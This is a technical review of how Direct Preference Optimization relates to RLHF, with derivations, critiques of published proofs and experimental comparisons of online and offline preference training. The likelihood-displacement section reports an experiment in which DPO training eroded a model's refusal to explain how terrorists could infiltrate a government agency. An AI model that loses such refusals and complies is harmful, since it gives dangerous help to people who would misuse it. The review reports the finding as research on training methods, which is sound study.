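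There are reasons for caution about the size of the DPO gains. A single organization, the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tuned all six models. The judge's verdicts agreed reasonably well with people's on a sample of 150 pairs, but the judge read whole explanations and may have favored some partly because they were fuller or more fluent. The task also tests whether a model can describe a third person's intent when asked to. A model could do that well and still fail to act on a user's intent, for example by answering "Explain this, I'm signing tomorrow" with a legal paraphrase.

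### Better inference or better answers

RLHF's gains could come from the model inferring more accurately what a person wants, or from it writing fuller, clearer or more agreeable answers while inferring intent about as well as before.

Several results favour the second explanation. Length accounted for about a third of the gap in summarization. Picking the best of 16 answers from an unchanged SFT model gave much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, and on summaries it gave more. InstructGPT also invented more detail than the SFT model, as one might expect if labellers had rewarded more detailed answers.

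But style can't easily explain one result from InstructGPT's toxicity tests. Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete the same sentences under two instructions, one asking for polite and respectful language and the other for language as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. When the instruction changed from polite to offensive, the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.29 for GPT-3, from 0.20 to 0.26 for the SFT model, and from 0.20 to 0.40 for InstructGPT. If InstructGPT had only learned a more pleasing style, its output would have stayed polite under both instructions. Instead, its output depended much more on what the user had asked for than GPT-3's did, while the SFT model's depended on it hardly more than GPT-3's. The effect was even larger at six billion parameters but small at 1.3 billion.

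The multi-step instructions in Kirk and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify, because completing every step takes effort but the user asked for every step. This report defines intent understanding by behaviour, so effort the user wanted counts as a better fit to intent. Only unwanted effort, such as an extra paragraph, should be set aside as style.

All of this concerns explicit intent, where the case that RLHF improves more than style is fairly strong. The case is weaker for implicit intent, because a model's win rate can rise without the model getting better at inferring what any individual user wants. Suppose RLHF teaches a model to use plain words and flag the deadline whenever a user asks it to explain a contract clause. Most labellers prefer that answer, so the model wins more comparisons. But a paralegal who writes "Explain this, I'm checking the wording" gets the same plain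 explanation as a customer who is signing tomorrow, and is worse off than with an SFT model that sometimes explained the clause in legal terms. A better test would send both users' messages to the model before and after RLHF, hold answer length fixed, and check whether the two answers differ more after RLHF.

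## How DPO learns from the same comparisons without reinforcement learning

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to look for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, even though a short formula already describes that policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula to give the reward for which any given policy is best. Developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without training a separate reward model or having the policy generate text during training.

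### From the best policy to a loss

The best policy for a reward r is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term measures how much more probable a response is under the best policy than under the reference model. Nobody can compute the second term, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

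But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) − β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)))

The last step is to replace π* with the policy in training, π, and to use the same loss as for a reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

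The expression inside σ is the margin. It depends on the probabilities of the winning and losing responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its two probabilities in advance. Training then uses gradient descent, as in SFT. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses.

The contract example shows that the algebra works. With β at 1, the best policy gives a probability of 0.21 to A, the legal paraphrase, and 0.78 to B, the plain explanation, while the reference model gives them 0.60 and 0.30. The log ratios are log(0.78/0.30) = 0.95 for B and log(0.21/0.60) = −1.05 for A, so the margin is 2, which equals the difference between their rewards. The policy therefore predicts that labellers will choose B 88% of the time, as the reward model did.

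### The implicit reward and the gradient

Rafailov and colleagues treat β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as an implicit reward, r̂(x, y), which is why their paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Under the best policy for the contract prompt, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.05, 0.95 and −2.05. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 1.05. As with a reward model's scores, a shift shared by every response to a prompt does not matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has exactly one shifted version that a policy can express in this way, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability.

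The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

A training step moves against this gradient, making the winning response more probable, as SFT would, and the losing response less probable. As in reward-model training, the σ term weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. A pair whose losing response has the higher implicit reward by 2 therefore gets about seven times the weight of a pair whose winning response is higher by 2. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate, presumably because nothing limited how far training lowered the probability of losing responses.

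Here, a pair is in the wrong order if the loser has the higher implicit reward, regardless of which response is more probable. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. This includes B and A, even though the reference model gives A twice the probability of B, because DPO measures change from the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin means only that the winner has become more probable relative to the loser than it was before training. The loser can still be the more probable of the two, and both can have become less probable.

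### What DPO still needs

DPO's loss uses only preferences, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that training usually starts with SFT, as it does in RLHF. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt, people choose between them, and DPO trains a copy of the SFT model on the choices. Developers who use a public set of comparisons often don't have the SFT model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the winning responses, so that the reference model has at least been trained on similar text.

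Skipping SFT would be risky because the loss depends on how likely B is relative to A, not on how likely the model is to write either. A base model that nearly always continues the contract with another clause could learn to favour B over A by a wide margin and still nearly always write another clause.

DPO needs the same human judgements as RLHF, so it also inherits labellers' misreadings of what users want. In its original form, DPO trains offline on responses collected beforehand, so the policy gets no feedback on the new answers it becomes likely to write.

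### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to six billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large was given the openings of film reviews and had to continue them positively. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved for a given KL divergence from the reference model. The classifier also produced the comparisons, six for each of 25,000 openings. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's scores as its reward. Both methods have the same objective, so this shows that PPO optimized it poorly.

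The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons OpenAI had collected for its earlier summarization project. The researchers started from a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge and no randomness in sampling, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. With more random sampling, PPO's results could drop to the level of the base model, while DPO's declined much less. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, though they agreed with one another on only 65% of these judgements. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%.

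For the third task, single-turn dialogue, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public comparisons of assistant replies. Of the methods that need little computation, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 rated above the winning replies in the test data. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for everyday use. The comparison with RLHF is weak here because the researchers had no working PPO model. A publicly available one did no better than the base model, so they used the best of 128 replies as a rough stand-in.

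These results showed that training with a simple loss could achieve much of what RLHF achieves, with less computation. They are weaker evidence that DPO is the better method, because PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) later got better results from carefully tuned PPO than from DPO.

### Responses that nobody compared

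Suppose labellers compare A and B many times but never see C, the advice to consult a lawyer. DPO's loss then depends only on how probable B is relative to A. The table compares three policies for the contract prompt, using the original rewards and a β of 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO margin, B over A | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
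| Best policy | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Policy favouring C | 0.021 | 0.078 | 0.90 | 2 | −2.55 |

B is 3.7 times as probable as A under both of the last two policies, so they have the same DPO loss. But under the last policy, nine out of ten customers get the least useful answer. That policy is far worse than the untrained reference model by RLHF's objective.

Xu and colleagues use a similar case to prove that every policy RLHF can produce also minimizes DPO's loss, but that RLHF can't produce every policy that does so. Their reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The data contain only one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Any policy that gives the second response a probability of zero then minimizes DPO's loss, including one that gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the third, which nobody has judged. RLHF can't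 produce this policy because it keeps the probability of the third response at zero, as in the reference model.

The proof depends on that zero. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so RLHF can in principle go wrong in the same way. The policy favouring C would be RLHF's best policy if the reward model scored A at 0, B at 2 and C at 5.55. That reward model would fit the comparisons of A and B well.

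The methods differ in how they treat a response C that is missing from the data. A reward model scores C based on what it has learned from other comparisons. When reinforcement learning samples C, both the score and the KL penalty apply to it. If the score is at all sensible, C becomes rarer. In DPO, the probability of C changes only as a side effect of the updates to the compared responses, A and B.

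Xu and colleagues saw this difference in an artificial test with eight prompts, eight possible responses and very small networks. The reward model, like DPO, overrated some of the responses missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of some of these responses from 0.11 to 0.23, but PPO kept them rare, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

DPO's loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but minimizing the loss can't guarantee the full protection of that penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that exactly the same loss follows from a weaker penalty, which covers only the responses in the comparisons and leaves the policy free to drift on all others. Under this weaker penalty, if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as the compared ones, the best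 policy gives every compared response at most 37% of its reference probability.

### When preferred answers become less probable

Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of the winning responses along with the losing ones, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's comparisons, where both probabilities could fall even as the gap between them grew.

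A winning response should sometimes become less likely. If labellers prefer A to C, A is a winning response, but its probability still falls from 0.60 to 0.21 under the best policy because B is better than both. The fall is a problem when the lost probability goes to text that is worse than the winner, and DPO's loss doesn't measure where it goes.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tracked the probability of individual winning responses. Of the probabilities that fell during the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three passes. GPT-4 also preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's less often as training continued: 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Overfitting could account for both declines, so this doesn't show that the falling probabilities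 made the summaries worse. With a modified loss that pulls a response's probability back towards its reference value more strongly the further it falls, the win rate stayed near 51% throughout, hardly an improvement on the starting model.

Displacement can also undo safety training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. At first, the model refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply.

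The same paper reports that earlier researchers linked displacement to pairs whose winner and loser have similar internal representations in the model. This is plausible, because lowering the probability of the loser's wording also lowers the probability of much of the winner's. Razin and colleagues found that removing such pairs could work better than adding an SFT term to the loss. But similar pairs can be very informative. If two plain explanations of the renewal clause differ only in saying "ninety days" or "thirty days", comparing them isolates the error that matters most to the customer.

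### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Given the same comparisons, reference model and β, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under two main conditions. The comparisons must determine the reward of every response, apart from a constant added to all of them, and the policy must be able to represent any set of probabilities. The two methods produce this policy only if training reaches the optimum.

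Labellers can meet the first condition without comparing every pair. Enough comparisons of A with B and of A with C would determine the relative rewards of all three. But a real dataset often has just two responses for a prompt, out of a vast number of possible ones. Coverage is therefore always incomplete, and both methods have to generalize from the comparisons labellers made.

The second condition fails because a language model has far fewer parameters than responses it could write. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show the consequences with three responses whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Their policy starts by giving each response a probability of one third. It has only one parameter, which can make the middle response more probable only by making the best one less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between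 the middle response and the worst, DPO raises the middle one's probability to fit them, which lowers the best one's. With β at 10, the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses become 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would move the parameter in the opposite direction.

This happens even with unlimited, accurate data and with every response well represented at the start, so better coverage alone would not prevent it. The outcome depends on which pairs the labellers compared most often. However, the example is deliberately tiny, and the analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. The analysis also gives RLHF the true reward, whereas a real reward model is imperfect. It is therefore hard to infer how much this problem affects a model with billions of parameters.

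People's choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If labellers prefer B to A 88% of the time and A to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer B to C 95% of the time. Suppose the real figure is only 80%, perhaps because some labellers think that anyone about to sign a contract should see a lawyer. Their order of preference is still consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce all three figures. Wills and colleagues prove that some error then remains however large the model being trained is. RLHF with a standard reward model has the same restriction.

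Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods need one more condition to be equivalent. In words, the reference model must not favour the losing response so strongly that RLHF's best policy still favours it. In symbols,

log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

For B and A, the left side is −0.69. At β = 1, the right side is −2, so the condition holds. At β = 4, the right side is −0.5 and the condition fails, so RLHF's best policy still gives A a higher probability (0.51) than B (0.42). Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives when the condition fails.

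Their proof doesn't establish this. At β = 4, the DPO margin of RLHF's best policy is 4 × [log(0.42/0.30) − log(0.51/0.60)], which is again 2. If labellers choose B 88% of the time, that margin minimizes DPO's average loss, so the two methods still agree. Yang and colleagues argue that they differ because a policy with a larger margin has a lower loss, but they count only the comparisons that B won. Once the 12% that A won are included, widening the margin from 2 to 3 raises the average loss from 0.37 to 0.41. If labellers chose B every time, a wider margin would always lower the loss, but that would also be true at β = 1, where the condition holds. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues say that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not their condition is met.

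The condition does identify a weakness of both methods. With a poor reference model and a large β, each can reach its optimum while the policy still favours the answer that labellers rejected. Yang and colleagues also trained models from reference models they had deliberately misaligned. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were between 15% and 18%, while their own variant, which requires a larger margin, reached 24% to 28%. They report no RLHF results from the same starting points, so the experiment shows that DPO depends on its reference model but not that RLHF would have done better.

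Many datasets record only one verdict per pair, so the same response always wins. Widening the margin then always lowers the loss for that pair, in both DPO and a reward model. If nothing else stopped it, training would keep pushing the losing response's probability towards zero based on one person's choice.

### Other preference-only objectives

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses this directly by giving the margin a target. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out, its loss for one comparison is

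[log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β)]²

When β is 0.1, the target gap is 5, and widening the gap beyond that raises the loss. IPO also has a different underlying reward, which is the probability that people would prefer the response to one drawn from the reference model.

KTO uses single responses that someone has marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. This suits feedback such as a thumbs-up, which seldom comes with a second response to compare.

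SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward. DPO adds up log ratios over the whole response, so if winning responses tend to be longer, its updates encourage longer responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes SimPO's averaging as a direct response to this bias. The drawback, as Yang and colleagues note, is that SimPO no longer corresponds to maximizing a reward with a KL penalty.

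ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single loss. This comes closest to removing the separate SFT stage, but ORPO still learns by imitating the winning responses.

Other early methods also tried to avoid reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues describe two of them. SLiC-HF requires the winner's log-probability to exceed the loser's by a fixed amount and adds an SFT term to keep the model close to good examples. RRHF trains on ranked lists of responses but still uses a reward model to rank them.

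None of these changes to the margin determines how far a policy should move. Hu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if DPO, IPO or any of a broad family of similar losses improves a model on prompts it handles badly, it also moves the model away from the ideal on prompts it already handles perfectly. Suppose the reference model already answered the contract prompt with B 78% of the time and A 21% of the time, matching the shares of people sending it who want each answer. DPO with β at 1 and the same rewards would raise B to 96% and cut A to 4%, so the paralegals would rarely get the wording they need. RLHF's objective has the same effect, because it multiplies the reference probabilities by the same factors.

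Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, again adjusted for length, SimPO scored 25.9%, DPO 25.1%, IPO 20.4%, KTO 17.4% and ORPO 17.3%, compared with 13.5% for the starting model. The ranking partly reflects the setup. The data came in pairs, so KTO's ability to learn from single responses didn't help, and the model had already been through SFT, which ORPO is designed to combine with preference training.

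## RLHF and DPO compared in experiments and combined in practice

When researchers compare RLHF with DPO, they usually change three things at once: the loss, whether a separate reward model scores the responses, and whether the policy trains on newly generated responses or old ones. RLHF has performed better in most of these comparisons. Newer experiments vary the three separately and suggest that the loss matters least.

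### Loss, reward model and fresh responses

Standard RLHF and standard DPO differ in all three respects, but developers can combine choices from both. In online DPO, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and the training program applies DPO's loss to that pair.

| Method | Loss | Separate reward model | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | Reinforcement learning | Yes | From the current policy |
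| Online DPO | DPO | Yes | From the current policy |
| Iterative or semi-online DPO | DPO | Yes | From a recent version of the policy |
| Offline DPO | DPO | Usually not | Collected beforehand |

Fresh responses could matter because a dataset collected beforehand may not contain the errors the policy now makes, such as writing "thirty days" instead of "ninety". SFT leaves some mistakes uncorrected for the same reason.

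### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

Early studies compared PPO with ordinary DPO, so all three differences could have contributed to their results. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. In tests judged by GPT-4, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, with the rest ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, with 36% wins to 28%.

On a second dataset, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO's results depended heavily on its starting model. When the starting model had been trained on unrelated instructions, only 55.4% of the DPO model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%, but a scoring model rated the resulting responses far less helpful than PPO's.

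The largest gap between PPO and DPO was in competitive programming, where automatic tests supplied the feedback. On a set of contest problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. It solved only 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments of code. The offline pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than the model's own attempts, which may have made the result worse. On another programming test, though, a seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after SFT.

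*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of skills. The researchers started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on five sets of comparisons, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each set. Before preference training, the model scored 44.2 on instruction following.

| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
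| Stack Exchange votes | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Nectar (AI-generated) | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback (AI-generated) | 52.8 | 54.4 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on three datasets and lower on two, with an average lead of 0.1 points. It led by more in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Across all the skills tested, PPO's average lead was 0.7 points.

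The choice of comparisons mattered far more for instruction following. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, scores ranged from 43.4, slightly below the SFT model, to 52.8. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, averages separate ratings of each response on qualities such as helpfulness. Using its single overall ratings instead lowered the score to 51.1.

PPO models scored only 0.1 points higher than DPO models on average for instruction following, because gains on some tests offset a loss on another. The score averages two versions of AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better answer, and IFEval, where a program checks constraints such as word limits. PPO models tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, by 3.4 points on the second, so they must have lost about three points or more on IFEval. PPO apparently made answers more appealing to the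 judge than DPO did, but less likely to obey explicit constraints. Ivison and colleagues also found that AlpacaEval scores kept rising with longer PPO training while IFEval scores fell.

Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model improved PPO only slightly. They tested two reward models trained on UltraFeedback by using each to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. The 13-billion-parameter model raised the average score by 5.8 points, and the 70-billion-parameter model raised it by 10.3. But PPO with the larger reward model scored only 1.4 points higher on instruction following than PPO with the smaller one.

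PPO's lead over DPO was wider with a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. The model's instruction-following score was 42.6 after SFT, 50.4 after DPO and 56.0 after PPO, with both DPO and PPO using UltraFeedback as preference data. The size of PPO's advantage therefore depends on the model and the data, and these experiments can't show which of the three differences produced it.

### Training on fresh responses

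*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss for online and offline training. This was IPO, the variant of DPO that gives the margin a target. The models were from Google's T5 family. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled four public datasets in place of people. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used them to fit a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled new responses from the policy.

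On all four datasets, online training achieved a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and a higher peak win rate. The gap was largest for summarization and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it but used one fixed configuration for online training.

One possible explanation they tested was that online training simply covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair of responses from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs were hardly better than the ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets. So a pair of responses seems to be most useful when the policy is currently likely to write something like it.

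Training on better responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, even though its responses were worse. This makes sense if a policy learns mainly from comparisons close to its own behaviour. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

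Offline training made the policy better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones in the dataset, with an accuracy of 60% to 70%. The online policies scored 50% or lower on the same pairs but wrote better responses. DPO-style losses train a policy to rank existing responses correctly, but Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and the quality of what the policy wrote.

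One difference remained in this experiment, because only the online runs used a separate preference model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by using an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score the responses in every run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already fine-tuned, on 1,000 user requests from WildChat. The starting model generated the responses for offline DPO, and the current policy generated them for online DPO. For semi-online DPO, the generating model was updated only once every few training steps.

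They ran the same comparison on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. The table shows results from these separate runs. GPT-4o judged the first two tests. Math500 is a set of competition-style problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
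| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline and online DPO used the same loss and the same source of judgements here, so the 23-point gap between them on AlpacaEval comes from fresh responses. Online DPO and GRPO both used fresh responses and the same reward but different losses, and they performed about equally well. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval and GRPO on Arena-Hard, and they were within a point of each other on mathematics. For this model at least, switching from reinforcement learning to DPO's loss reduced performance little when both used fresh responses.

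The responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the generating model only once every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On WildChat requests, updating it every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating it every 5 or 10 steps gave most of the benefit. Tang and colleagues similarly found that lightly shuffling the online data did no harm.

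These results seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that iterative DPO made a model worse at programming, but a difference in method may partly explain this. When the model failed to write a correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the winning response, so many pairs included text that the model would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts.

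The AlpacaEval gains are an imperfect measure of how well the models understand what users intend. Athene-RM-8B tends to give long answers higher scores, and the policies' answers grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when they chose which checkpoint to test, and AlpacaEval's score also adjusts for it, but the final judge was still an AI model with its own biases.

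### What a separate reward model adds

Online training produces new responses that must be judged, so it nearly always uses a reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) asked how much of the benefit of online training comes from the reward model itself. They used small Pythia models and Anthropic's dialogue prompts, and a larger model instead of people labelled the response pairs and judged the final results. Offline DPO trained on the labelled pairs. Iterative DPO trained a reward model on the same pairs, then ran three rounds in which the policy wrote eight responses per prompt and the reward model chose the best and worst.

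They also introduced DP3O, a method that uses a reward model without generating new responses. It first fits the reward model to the comparisons, then uses it to estimate how likely the chosen response in each of those same pairs was to be preferred. If people chose response B over A but the reward model gives B only a 70% chance of being preferred, DP3O adjusts DPO's loss to aim partly for 70% instead of treating the preference for B as certain.

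The table gives win rates for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, first against the starting model and then against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Against starting model | Against preferred responses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

Averaged over the two measures, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but this overstates the similarity, since the two differ by eight points in the second column. The result fits their more careful statement that an explicit reward model is a substantial factor in the gap and that fresh data probably contributes too.

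A separate reward model seems to help, even though it learns from the same comparisons as DPO's policy, because it judges new responses better. DPO's policy is also a kind of reward model, since its implicit reward ranks responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that the separate model was better at picking the best and worst of between 2 and 16 new responses. DP3O also did worse when they used a DPO-trained policy instead of a separate reward model to supply the confidence levels.

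The difference may lie in how the two models produce a score. A separate reward model processes the whole response and uses a small final layer to turn its internal representation into one number. The implicit reward sums a log ratio for every token, and each ratio depends on an output layer with weights for the entire vocabulary. This gives the policy many more ways to fit a set of preference labels, including memorizing them. When Zhang and colleagues flipped preference labels at random, the policy could memorize them, while the separate reward model did no better than guessing.

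A reward model's errors also carry over into the model trained with it. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, with an average win rate of 54.4% compared with 49.1%. With 45% flipped, which makes the labels nearly random, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO's was 37.6%. Each round of iterative DPO treated the reward model's errors as correct and trained further on them. DP3O did best at both noise levels.

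The benefit was smaller on larger models. With Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback comparisons, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 6.2% after SFT to 18.2% with DPO and 19.3% with DP3O. The two methods tied on MT-Bench. So the experiments with small models and simulated labellers show that a separate reward model can help, but they may overstate the benefit for a stronger model.

### When judging is easier than producing

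All these results are odd, because a reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons do. Responses that the policy generates and the reward model labels add no new human judgements either. In principle, the comparisons already give offline DPO all the information it needs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution. This holds however few comparisons there are and however poorly they cover the possible responses. When a reference model is added, the result also assumes that the policy can represent the ideal solution.

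Their experiments contradict the theory's prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO's loss throughout and starting the reward model and the policy from the same SFT checkpoint. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and training used the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

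Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for online DPO's advantage. Adding prompts to nearly triple the training data barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples didn't simply make the optimization easier. Online DPO still improved the offline policy when all the training responses came from a single model, which counts against the idea that reward models were making better use of varied comparisons. A stronger pull towards the reference model couldn't explain the gap, because both versions used the same penalty.

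The surviving explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A few examples may be enough to teach a model to judge routes, since it only has to learn that good ones reach the exit without passing through walls. Producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction, so the model needs examples that cover all of them.

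In the same way, a reward model might learn from a modest number of comparisons that a good explanation of a contract clause states the deadline correctly in plain words. A policy has to learn which token to write at each position, for any clause a user might paste in. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, which many different policies fit equally well. RLHF first fits a simple reward to the comparisons, then searches only among policies that do well under that reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to fitting the comparisons while searching a smaller set of policies, provided that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the reward. In their account, reinforcement learning makes the search easier without adding information.

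This depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. A good deal of evidence supports that tendency, although researchers disagree about its cause. The finding that a DPO policy could memorize random labels but a separate reward model could not fits this account well.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This is indirect evidence that judging is simpler, since a small model might do well for other reasons, and summarization is only one task.

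The account also suggests that reinforcement learning should help less with intent when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Checking whether an explanation of a contract gives the right deadline is easier than writing the explanation. But deciding whether the person who sent the contract is a worried customer or a paralegal is just as hard for the reward model as for the language model, because both see the same message. If the message doesn't make this clear, the reward model can't supply the missing fact, however many new responses it scores.

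### The case for DPO

Offline DPO trains quickly, largely because it skips the slow step of generating responses during training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it took about a third as long as iterative DPO and still beat the starting model in nearly four out of five comparisons. A team with a limited budget may get more from spending the savings on better preference data, since Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of dataset changed instruction-following scores by more than nine points, while the choice of algorithm changed them by almost nothing on average.

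PPO is also easy to get wrong. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO with a batch size of 64 cut a model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. These changes mattered less in dialogue, where PPO scored nearly as well without them.

DPO needs tuning too. Swamy and colleagues tuned its settings extensively and got much better results than earlier papers had reported. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training often diverged suddenly, and they fixed many of these runs by changing a small constant in the optimizer. Online DPO had a separate problem on mathematics, where responses could get shorter until accuracy fell if the researchers never updated the reference model.

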